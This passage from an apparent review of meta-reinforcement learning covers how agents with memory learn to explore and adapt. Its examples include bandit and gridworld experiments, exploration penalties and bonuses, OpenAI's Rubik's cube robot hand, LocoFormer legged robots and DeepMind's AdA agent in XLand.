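The bandit agent did best with a memory of 256 tokens and worse with longer ones, and Rentschler and Roberts don't explain why. A longer window may have included more experience from earlier tasks, which the agent had to learn to ignore. The agent with the shorter window also saw more variety at each training step, because keeping the number of tokens per batch constant meant 128 separate streams of experience at 256 tokens but only 32 at 1,024. Or the difference could be chance, since the margins of error, about ±0.055, come from 1,000 test runs and probably don't cover the variation between separately trained models.

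### No credit for later attempts

When Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between attempts to 0, the gridworld score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but performance in the bandit did not drop appreciably. They had expected exploration to disappear, because this setting trains the agent to maximize only the reward from its next pull.

They explain the result with an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payoff for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. A network trained by Q-learning should instead output each arm's average payoff, but its estimates are imperfect and vary in complicated ways with the exact contents of the context. If the errors are large when the agent has seen little of an arm and shrink as evidence builds up, picking the arm with the highest estimate works much like Thompson sampling.

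To check this, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent many times on the same arms, each time after a different stretch of random play. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform with experience. This fits their account, but they acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical basis yet.

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that maximizing immediate reward already produces some exploration. Suppose every payoff probability is equally likely, and an agent with exact Bayesian estimates always pulls the arm with the highest one. If its first pull fails, its estimate for that arm drops from 1/2 to 1/3, while the estimate for an untried arm is still 1/2, so the agent switches. More generally, it leaves its first arm as soon as failures outnumber successes. For an arm that pays with probability p > 1/2, the chance that this never happens is (2p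 − 1)/p, and for any other arm it is zero. Averaged over all values of p, this gives 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. So in a long enough lifetime, an agent that maximizes only the next expected reward still tries a second arm in about 69% of tasks. Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by total reward, which doesn't distinguish this kind of switching from strategies like Thompson sampling.

The gridworld result has a similar complication, because the agent still received credit for rewards later in the same attempt, so searching for an unknown goal could be rewarded within that attempt. Credit between attempts matters more once the agent knows a route to the goal, because looking for a shorter one may reduce the reward in the current attempt and help only in later ones. Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate when the agent has to estimate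 rewards over many steps.

### How much of the exploration emerged

Rentschler and Roberts describe the exploration as emergent because they gave no reward for it, but the training data weaken that description. The agent never acted during training. It learned from streams of experience in which a program chose every action at random, so it saw the results of exploration without having to explore. Their paper lists ε-greedy among the conventional methods that build exploration in, and choosing every action at random is ε-greedy with ε set to 1.

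The agent could not learn what to do by copying the random data, because random play ignores past results and never settles on a good arm. It had to work out from the rewards when another try was worthwhile and when to stop, since no other part of the system contained that rule.

The tests also began with random play, which filled the context window before the agent's first move. If that play had come from the task being tested, the agent would have started with information it had not gathered. The agent's early choices varied widely, which suggests that the play did not come from that task. But the random play did help vary the agent's first choices. A network that always takes the highest estimate would make the same first choice every time from an empty context, so the pseudo-random behaviour depended partly on randomness that the experimenters supplied.

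Llama had also been trained on a huge amount of text, and may have had some ability to learn from examples before its first bandit task. The experiment therefore can't show that the three conditions are enough for a network that starts from random weights. The earlier experiments with recurrent networks are better evidence for that, although their training also included other aids, such as the bonus Wang and colleagues gave for random choices.

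In the gridworld, the agent seemed to search first and then use what it had found. Over ten runs in one grid, it spent about 9% of its time in holes during the first three attempts and 0.2% after the seventh. But it wasn't reliable. In some runs it never found the goal, and in the worst of these it wasted its time walking into walls. In others it found a goal early by luck and stopped looking.

### Varied tasks with little to infer

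Rentschler and Roberts changed how long each task lasted, but they always kept the tasks different from one another. Variation alone doesn't guarantee that an agent has anything useful to infer. For example, an agent might have to cross an empty room where some moves fail and leave it in place, with a failure rate that differs between lifetimes. Whatever the failure rate, the best policy is to keep heading for the goal, so remembering past failures doesn't help.

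Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, examined a room like this and two other simulated worlds. Dynamics randomisation means changing the hidden physics, such as masses or forces, from one lifetime to the next. They measured what they call predictive headroom, which is the average reduction in a predictor's log-loss on the next state when it is given the hidden parameter as well as the agent's current state and action. In symbols, it is I(θ; s′ | s, a), the information that the parameter θ carries about the next state s′ beyond what the state s and action a show.

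| World | All locations equally common | Locations the agent visits | Visited locations, allowing for what they reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden wind pushes the agent | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Moves fail at a hidden rate | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Hidden corner attracts the agent | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom, shown in the last column, is low in all three worlds, but for different reasons. The failure rate has little effect on the next state. The wind has a large effect, but it blows the agent towards one side of the room, where the wall stops it from drifting further. A predictor without memory can then infer the wind's direction from the agent's position. Smirnov and colleagues removed this evidence by moving the agent to a random place every ten steps, and the headroom in the windy world rose from 0.078 to 0.411.

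An agent without memory can seem to adapt to hidden physics because its observations contain clues about the physics. Researchers can check for this by training a memoryless agent on the same tasks.

Low headroom does not prove that such an agent would get as much reward as one with memory. Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies. They measured one-step-ahead predictions under random actions, and their measure leaves out rewards. A bandit would have no headroom because its hidden payoffs don't affect the next state, yet an agent must infer those payoffs to do well.

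### When early exploration costs too much

Even if an agent has plenty to infer and enough memory, it may never learn to explore during training. In the two-arm task, for example, an agent that gives up the risky arm too early never learns to use the result of trying it.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that RL² and two later methods fall into this trap on several simple kinds of task. In each, exploring lowers the immediate reward and pays off only if the agent then uses what it found consistently. An untrained agent can't do that, so exploring lowers its total reward and training discourages it. (Wang and colleagues' agent escaped on the eleven-armed bandit, perhaps because following the hint on just 6% of later pulls would repay its cost.)

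Norman and Clune's first task was a bandit with 100 pulls. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others gave 0 on average, though some were much better than 0.5. Four of five RL² networks learned to pull the safe arm every time, for a total reward of exactly 50. Thompson sampling scored 123. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well, even though the task now offered less reward. The change removed only the expected loss from exploring and left the network and its memory alone, which is strong evidence that this loss had caused the failure.

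In the second task, the agent searched a dark grid for hidden rewards that were equally likely to take any value between −4 and 2. The rewards reappeared in the same places in each of ten attempts. A new location gives a reward of −1 on average. One location in three has a positive reward, averaging 1, so each new location brings an expected gain of 1/3 in every later attempt. Exploring therefore increases the total reward only if the agent reliably returns to the good locations more than three times. RL² networks learned to hardly move and earned 0.2 in total.

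The third task was a maze with three visible objects, each with a 30% chance of being worth +1 and otherwise worth −1. RL² networks learned to spin on the spot, which earned no reward in any test.

Norman and Clune address this by training two policies that share most of one network. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in its next attempt. The explore policy is rewarded only when the exploit policy does better after receiving the results of the exploration, so low rewards while exploring no longer count against it. After training, they test how many attempts the agent should spend exploring before it switches to exploiting.

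| Task | RL² | First-Explore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit with a safe arm | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Dark grid | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Maze | 0.00 | 0.47 |

In the dark grid, First-Explore spent its first two attempts exploring. In the maze, it scored not far below 0.64, an upper limit on any agent's average score.

The remedy is less simple than the original recipe because a designer now separates exploring from exploiting and fixes when the agent switches. It also rewards each exploratory attempt only for its effect on the next exploit attempt, so it may miss information that is useful only in combination with later discoveries. And because the explore policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, penalties do little to keep it away from danger. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef whose experiments damage the kitchen or hurt someone.

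Rentschler and Roberts's training data could not produce this trap, because the random program kept trying everything regardless of the rewards. But random play becomes less useful as tasks get longer, because it rarely reaches the rewards that would show the value of a good strategy.

### A penalty of less than one percent

The penalty for exploring doesn't have to be large. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so the agent could learn it by trial and error within 128 steps. Reaching the end earned a reward of 1.

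In a second version, each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128, less than 1% of the reward for success. An agent that knows the path takes no wrong steps, so the best possible behaviour is the same in both versions. The researchers tried six network designs, five with memory and one without. They also tried two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which added a small reward during training for reaching unfamiliar observations. The table gives the percentage of successful test runs, averaged over ten training runs.

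| Network | No penalty | No penalty, E3B | Penalty | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 31 | 25 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 0 | 55 | 57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 0 | 58 | 59 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network failed completely. The agents still moved at random, but only among known safe squares, until time ran out. A better memory didn't help, because the agents had stopped collecting useful information.

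Either bonus got the agents exploring again, and it didn't have to be larger than the penalty. NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty per step, yet it worked about as well as E3B's, which was 2.6 times the penalty. How much the agents gained then depended on their type of memory. GatedDeltaNet and RetNet, two newer designs, succeeded in more than half of the tests, while the GRU and LSTM succeeded in less than 20%.

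On the hidden path, the networks needed both memory and a bonus, which limits how far Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion extends. They showed that an agent can learn to explore without a bonus, and suggested that designers might do better to concentrate on memory than on bonuses.

Bonuses can also lower the success rate. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded agents directly for each step forward along the path, RetNet succeeded in 75% of tests without a bonus and 61% with the E3B bonus. The direct reward already taught the network which steps to remember. Rewarding agents just as often for something irrelevant, returning to familiar squares, had no such benefit, and without a bonus all the networks with memory succeeded in 7% of tests or fewer.

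A similar penalty caused no collapse in another task, where the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it until a junction. That task had no safe place where the agent could avoid the penalty indefinitely. Three of the five networks with memory still performed at chance there until a bonus led them to look at the object. The bonuses made almost no difference in a third task, where every agent saw the same kind of sequence to memorise regardless of its actions.

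### What added components contribute

RL² uses reward alone to teach a network what to remember, what to infer and when to explore. Several later methods add a component for one of these jobs. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adds an explicit belief about the task. A recurrent network summarises the agent's experience as a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task. During training, a second network uses this summary to predict observations and rewards from the whole lifetime, including those still to come. The policy receives both the means and the variances, so the agent's actions can depend on how uncertain it is about the task. After training, the prediction network isn't needed and the weights stay fixed. Zintgraf and colleagues note that removing the prediction network and its training objective reduces the method to RL².

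In a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal, VariBAD agents searched the possible squares systematically. From the third attempt onward, they did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level on its second attempt, while posterior sampling took six attempts. On simulated walking robots, RL² and VariBAD were the only methods tested that adapted within the first attempt, but RL² learned more slowly and less steadily than VariBAD. Prediction seems to give the memory a clearer training signal than reward does, as Kuo and colleagues found with the Tiger task.

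But a better belief doesn't give an agent a reason to explore. In Norman and Clune's maze, VariBAD agents spun in place, as RL² agents did.

Added components can look more useful than they are, partly because they are compared with poor versions of the plain method. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with specialised methods on the partially observable decision problems (POMDPs) that other researchers had used to promote those methods. The plain agent did at least as well on 18 of 21 tasks. Its success depended on details unrelated to learning to learn. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, swapping one standard outer algorithm for another raised the reward from 311 to 2,124. In a simple meta-learning task, the agent failed when its actor and critic shared one memory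 and succeeded when each had its own.

The best settings differed between groups of tasks, and Ni and colleagues chose them after trying many combinations. Their result therefore shows what plain recurrent training can achieve with enough tuning, but someone using it for the first time might do much worse.

VariBAD still won on two tasks in which a simulated robot had to discover which direction to run, but its explicit belief may not be the reason. Ni and colleagues point out that even when the agent knew the direction from the start, their outer algorithm did worse on these robots than VariBAD's.

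The newest of these methods, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), improves the memory itself. The memory is a small network that takes a gradient step after each observation, even during testing, when the agent's other weights stay fixed. This network resets at the start of each attempt, but a second component stores a summary of each attempt for the agent to consult later. METTA is dedicated machinery in the sense used here because its memory uses gradient descent by design.

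METTA succeeded more than half the time on kinds of robot-arm tasks it had not trained on, beating RL² and VariBAD by a wide margin. But Najar and colleagues ran the competing methods with their default settings, and the results from Ni and colleagues suggest that tuning might narrow the gap. Comparisons between versions of METTA are more reliable because everything else stays the same. In a maze that gave a reward only at the goal, switching off the gradient steps greatly reduced success on new combinations of start and goal. Switching them off made little difference on a varied set of robot tasks in which the agent could see the goal.

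Najar and colleagues then tried a pushing task with a hidden goal. The version with gradient steps did much better on the first attempt, before there were any summaries to consult. The version without gradient steps improved as its summaries accumulated, but was still behind after 25 attempts.

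## A robot hand that adapts to physical conditions it was not told about

Learning by trial and error takes so much practice that most robots would wear out or break, so researchers often train a policy in simulation and then copy it to the real robot. But no simulator gets friction, weight and motor strength exactly right, and a policy that depends on the simulator's values can fail on the real robot. Researchers therefore vary the training tasks by drawing new values for these properties in each simulated lifetime, a method called domain randomisation. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world may resemble conditions the policy was trained on.

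In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered hand. They wanted to transfer a skill from simulation to reality, but the training also met the conditions for learning to learn. The policy was an LSTM, so it had memory, and the physics varied between lifetimes, stayed largely fixed within each one and affected which movements worked. The researchers expected inner learning to emerge and tested for it.

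### What memory adds

Suppose a robot has to turn a joint by 10 degrees. One unit of command turns it by half a degree if the motor is weak and by 2 degrees if it is strong, and the policy's input doesn't show which motor the robot has. A command of 8 units is the best compromise, because the weak motor then stops 6 degrees short and the strong one overshoots by 6. A policy with memory can compare the command with the movement, identify the motor, and remove the remaining error on the next move. If the joint can start on either side of its target, a policy without memory has to make the same compromise on every move, which leaves 60% of the error each time.

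This kind of compromise can make a policy cautious and imprecise when randomisation is very broad, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns. Sometimes no compromise works. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems that no single linear controller can keep stable using only the current state, although one that also uses recent history can. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) suggests that the same is true of the hand. If no single policy works under every condition, and a network is too small to memorise a solution for each, the network has to adapt. Memory helps only if the current observation doesn't already reveal the physics, and Smirnov and colleagues found that it often does.

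### Letting performance set the ranges

Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulated hand, calibrated to match the real one, so that no property varies.
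2. In about half of the runs, choose one property, such as friction, and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the other properties at random and count how many goals the policy reaches.
3. After 240 runs at one end of a range, take the average. If it is at least 20 goals, move that end outwards a little. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards.
4. Use the other runs, with every property drawn at random, to train the policy, and keep repeating the process.

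By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's cube from 49 to 66 mm.

A simulator can't vary an effect that nobody has modelled. To imitate such effects, the researchers added a small network that disturbed the hand's movements and pushed the cube, with new random weights in each lifetime. This worked better than an opponent trained to make the policy fail, which they attribute to the greater diversity of random networks.

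### Results on the real hand

The researchers first compared policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The table gives the average number of successes over 500 runs in simulation and ten on the real hand. The widths are averages over all the randomised properties, relative to the narrowest automatic version.

| Randomisation | Width of ranges | Successes, simulation | Successes, real hand |
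| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set by hand | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the hand-set policy and the large automatic one, which trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the automatic one had five times as many successes on the real hand. The XL and XXL policies also had more training and computing power, so wider ranges may not explain all of their advantage. The hand-set ranges were also out of date, because OpenAI had tuned them a year earlier to the hardware it had then. A policy trained on them averaged 18.8 successes on that hardware, but only 4.0 after the hardware changed.

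For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the sequence of moves, and the network had to carry them out. Each test started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns, which is as hard for the hand as solving it. The best policy completed half the sequence in six of ten trials and the whole sequence in two, which are the 60% and 20% success rates that OpenAI announced. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the system got halfway in two trials and never finished. The policy with manually set ranges never got halfway, even with the sensors.

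Besides randomisation, a more accurate simulation of the hand contributed to the improvement, raising the average from 4.8 successes to 14.3 on a simplified cube with two turning faces. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that researchers across the field combine randomisation, calibration and adaptation, and need matched experiments to tell how much each contributes. Akkaya and colleagues didn't train a version of the hand's policy without memory, so the real-world results don't show how much inner learning helped. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had already reported that policies with memory coped with more variation and worked better on a real robot.

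### Wiping the memory, changing the physics and breaking a joint

Akkaya and colleagues tested directly for inner learning in simulation, where they could run 10,000 trials. In each trial, the policy had to turn the cube onto a new face 50 times with its weights frozen. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. Early in a trial, the policy was also much more likely to drop the cube or run out of time. The timings include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise the average would improve as trials with harder conditions ended early, even if the policy learned nothing.

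Learning explains only part of this improvement. The cube starts in a random position, and after a few flips it sits better in the hand. To separate the two effects, the researchers wiped the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips but left the cube and the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. The slowdown was clearly smaller than at the start of the trial, and failures stayed close to zero, so the cube's position accounts for part of the early difficulty. The memory wipe also removes information about how the cube is moving, because the policy's inputs give positions but not speeds.

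In another test, the researchers changed all the randomised physical properties partway through a trial and left the memory intact. The policy slowed down and recovered as before, but failed more often than after a memory wipe, plausibly because it kept making movements that suited the old physics. That can be worse than having no information about the physics.

Disabling a random joint also caused a jump in failures, which then gradually became less common. Training had varied motor strength and joint range, but the list of randomised properties doesn't include a disabled joint. Policies that had the broken joint from the start kept improving over all 50 flips, though they never did as well as policies with an intact hand. Policies that lost the joint partway through never quite caught up with those that had started without it. They may have been slow to overwrite what they had stored about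 the intact hand, or they may have had less time to adapt to the broken one.

The evidence from the real hand is weaker. The hand often dropped the cube in the first few moves or after being stuck on a difficult turn for a while. The researchers suggest that in the second case the memory had lost information needed for flips. The hand could still make several moves when it wore a rubber glove, when some fingers were tied together, or when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the researchers did not count its successes.

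### What the memory contained

To find out what the policy had stored in its memory, Akkaya and colleagues trained small networks to predict from that memory whether a physical property was above or below average. At the start of a trial, the predictions were no better than chance. After a few seconds, they were correct more than 80% of the time for the size of the cube, but only 50–60% of the time for the weight of the Rubik's cube. Predictions of weight were more accurate for the block policy, which tosses the block, so weight matters more to its task.

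The memory never held a precise measurement of the cube's size. When a network read the memory to predict which of eight equal ranges the size fell in, it remained about as uncertain as if four of them were equally likely. The researchers infer that the policy keeps only the information it needs.

As with Mikulik and colleagues' networks, some of this accuracy might have been possible without training, but the hand study did not test an untrained network. Among the block policies, accuracy for block size rose from 68% with the small automatic ranges to 83% with the XL ones. Training therefore seems to improve what the memory stores, although the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

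### Learning or identification?

Akkaya and colleagues trained each policy on a single task, so they define meta-learning narrowly, as learning how the environment responds to actions. They note that engineers call this online system identification. A sceptic could therefore say that the skill of turning a cube is already in the weights, and that the memory only estimates a few numbers describing the environment.

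However, the policy faced far more than a few unknown numbers. The random network that disturbed the hand had over 140,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. The policy couldn't have recovered those in a few seconds, so at most it could respond to their overall effect. No one told it which properties to estimate. Like RL², it learned from reward alone, which makes it what *MATE* (2026) calls a black-box method.

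Learning and identification also don't seem to differ in kind. An agent playing a bandit only has to identify the arms' payoff probabilities, and most people would call that learning. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) connects the two mathematically. It bounds how much a policy can lose when it moves from simulation to reality by turning the problem into one of designing an efficient learning algorithm. This makes sense because a learning algorithm is itself a policy with memory, so the best policy with memory should do at least as well as any learning algorithm.

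The difference is how much the weights already encode. The hand's weights contain nearly everything about manipulating a cube, so the policy has little left to learn in a lifetime and learns it within seconds. With the same weights, the hand couldn't learn to tie a knot. This limit matters most when the real physics is outside the training range. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticises adaptation from history for relying on learned correlations instead of a model that predicts what actions will do. Its own method adapts an already trained walking policy to the new physics.

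### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that memory can help outside the training range. Its transformer was trained on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. Earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds of history, but this one can use up to about 18 seconds and keeps its memory after a fall. As in RL², it is trained to maximize reward over the whole series of attempts.

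They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not been trained on. The score is the average progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GRU with the same training | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a short memory, told the robot's dimensions | 0.78 |
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Transformer trained on that particular robot | 0.99 |

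The GRU's low score is another case where the design of the memory mattered. Practice made little difference on average, partly because the policy also adapts during the test. It helped more on the hardest robot, a two-legged one without ankles, raising the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

On real robots, the policy adapted to changes that were not part of its training. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely enough to walk. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These tests go beyond the hand study, which measured inner learning only in simulation. But they are individual demonstrations without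 success rates, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat them with the memory wiped between attempts.

Results for robot hands are more mixed. *DexFormer* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 300 variants of three hands, also using automatic domain randomisation. Giving the policy five steps of history instead of one raised its average success in simulation from 73.0% to 77.5%. Success rose a lot for one hand and slightly for another, but fell for the third. The real hand ran a simpler feedforward network trained to copy the policy, so its results provide little evidence about memory.

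Memory also helps some robots whose controllers were not trained this way. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot, keeping the model's weights frozen. Across 12 tasks, it succeeded in 2 of 36 trials when it couldn't see its earlier actions and their results, and in 19 when it could. Adding a planner and a store of lessons from earlier attempts raised this to 23. The benefit of seeing this history depended on the model. On three tasks that involved picking up small objects, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 0 to 4 successes in nine trials, while Sol 5.6 went from 1 to 0.

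These gains may come from avoiding repeated mistakes rather than from learning about the physics. A model without history can't tell whether it has already tried a grasp, so it may repeat one that failed. Zeng and colleagues don't establish which parts of the history produced the gains.

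## Agents trained on a vast set of generated 3D tasks

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tested the same approach on a harder problem in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The robot hand's policy only had to learn how one particular cube and hand would respond, while their agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), had to discover which actions lead to success in tasks that differed in layout, goals and rules. AdA is essentially an RL² agent with a much larger memory and billions of training tasks.

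### Worlds with hidden rules

The tasks come from XLand, a simulator that generates 3D landscapes containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls in three colours. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the first version, in which a task combines a world with a game and sometimes other players. The agent sees a small first-person picture and receives its goal in code, such as "hold a black cube". It earns reward for every frame in which the goal is met.

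AdA's version adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. To make a task, the generator picks a goal and then a chain of rules that produces the objects the goal requires. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects, and dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs and leave only useless objects. Finally, it hides some of the rules from the agent, completely or partly.

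The hidden rules make memory useful. An agent can't tell by looking which objects combine, so it has to try them. But it can't just try everything, because one wrong combination may make the goal unreachable until the next attempt. The rules stay fixed for the whole lifetime, like the payoffs in the two-arm task.

XLand can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. The tasks for the main single-player agent came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

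### Memory, curriculum and teacher

An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. The objects then return to their starting places, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, a lifetime consists of one to six attempts, and the agent can see how many remain. The outer algorithm, Muesli, is a general reinforcement learning method. It adjusts the policy and also trains the network to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities a few steps ahead.

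The agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its activity from earlier steps and uses it in later ones. Each of its six layers can draw on the previous 300 steps, or 40 seconds. Because each layer builds on the output of the layer below, the top layer can in principle receive information from up to 1,800 steps ago, or four minutes, which is just enough to cover six attempts of the maximum length.

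Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so the team tested two ways of choosing better ones:

- **No-op filtering** runs the agent ten times on a new task and compares it with a policy that does nothing. The task goes into training only if doing nothing isn't enough, the agent doesn't already succeed most of the time, and its results vary.
- **Prioritised level replay** keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent seems to have the most left to gain. It estimates this from the errors in the agent's value predictions during the last attempt. Large errors in earlier attempts might only mean that the agent was still exploring.

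The main agent used the second method. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method measures complexity.

For its first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a teacher, a smaller agent that the team had trained from scratch in the same way. In this process, called distillation, AdA chose its own actions while training pushed its action probabilities towards the teacher's. Training the single-player agent took five weeks on 64 specialised chips, including one week for the teacher, and AdA was still improving at the end.

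### One task, attempt by attempt

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One of the two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to create it. The landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

In its first attempt or two, AdA tries different combinations of objects and finds either the cube or the dead end. After a dead end, it can't earn any reward for the rest of that attempt. But the objects return on the next attempt, and an agent that remembers what happened can avoid the pair that vanished. Once AdA has found the right combination, it stops experimenting and collects the correct objects more efficiently on each attempt, which leaves more time to hold the cube. With eight attempts, more than it ever had in training, its score on the last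 one is close to that of a copy whose weights the team had trained further on the test tasks.

The best policy for the two-arm task depends on how many pulls remain, but AdA doesn't adjust its exploration to the number of attempts it has. Its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight, even though it could see how many it had. Bauer and colleagues think ignoring the number of attempts may be the best policy in XLand, or that training made the agent short-sighted by rewarding every attempt and discounting later ones.

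The first explanation is plausible, because in many of these tasks the agent gets no reward until it finds the right combination. Searching is then the best policy even if the agent has only one attempt. This may also be why AdA kept exploring during training, unlike Norman and Clune's RL² agents, which stopped.

### More attempts, and a comparison with people

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the XLand generator, with lifetimes of 1 to 13 attempts. The score was the reward in the last attempt, relative to the best result of the further-trained copy. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. Scores rose especially sharply with the second attempt and kept rising up to the thirteenth. On its first attempt, AdA did at least as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so its ability to improve didn't make it worse at the start.

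A separate agent, trained on a mixture of one-player and two-player tasks, improved on almost 90% of the two-player ones. Copies of this agent also learned to divide the work within a lifetime. In one task, a wall separated them and they had to pass objects over it in a particular order.

To compare AdA with people, the team designed 30 test tasks by hand. One hundred players first practised on 23 other tasks. Each player then did every test task in a single session of one to eight attempts, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts. People and AdA both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. Players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores.

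"Human timescale" refers to how many attempts the agent needs once its weights are frozen. Before that, AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is over a century of play at the simulator's full speed of 30 frames per second. The human players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience handling objects.

### What happened at larger scale

| What the team increased | Range | Effect on test scores |
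| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in the transformer | 6 to 265 million | Higher, especially with more attempts |
| Reach of the memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher, especially with more attempts |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher, with a greater benefit for the larger of two models |
| Longest lifetime in training | 6 to 24 attempts | Much higher in late attempts |

The first two rows are the best evidence that inner learning itself grows with scale. The advantage of bigger models grew with the number of attempts, but it should have been about the same on every attempt if they were only better at moving around and recognising objects. The gains were also large on the tasks where agents scored lowest.

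When the team gave every model the same total amount of computation, models with about 57 million transformer weights performed best, and larger ones did worse. Longer memories still helped with the same amount of computation.

The comparison in the last row resembles Rentschler and Roberts's experiment with lifetimes, but on a larger scale. Agents trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after about thirteen attempts. Agents trained on up to 24 attempts, with a memory that reached four times as far back, kept improving in lifetimes of over half an hour. The longer memory didn't help without longer training lifetimes, because short lifetimes never required the agent to use it.

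Adding tasks also helps only if they are complex enough. The team trained models on the same games in a single empty room, with 5,000 different starting arrangements of the objects instead of varied landscapes. In the empty room, performance fell as models grew beyond 42 million transformer weights, while in varied landscapes it was still improving at 75 million, the largest size compared. The two groups of models had different teachers, which may explain part of the difference.

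### Training aids or machinery for learning to learn?

Removing AdA's components one at a time hurt its performance badly. The agent failed to adapt when a plain recurrent network of the same size replaced the transformer. Giving the recurrent network access to 64 of its own stored states recovered most of the lost performance. Drawing tasks at random instead of using a curriculum gave much lower scores on both first and later attempts. Without a teacher, the model with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million.

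Researchers also use most of these ingredients, including transformers, Muesli and distillation, to train agents on a single task. None of the three specifies how to learn a new task. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and total experience was equal. Bauer and colleagues suspect that it lets the student avoid poor internal representations that agents form early in training. The teacher was trained the same way, so it can't have given the student a learning procedure from outside that training.

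The curriculum comes closest to a component built specifically for learning to adapt. Prioritised level replay was originally a method for ordinary training, but the team changed it to judge tasks by the agent's last attempt, so that it would select tasks the agent still can't do well after a chance to adapt. Its advantage over no-op filtering was largest when the agent had many attempts. However, the curriculum only selects training tasks and plays no part after training. The agent still has to learn what to try, what to remember and when to stop exploring.

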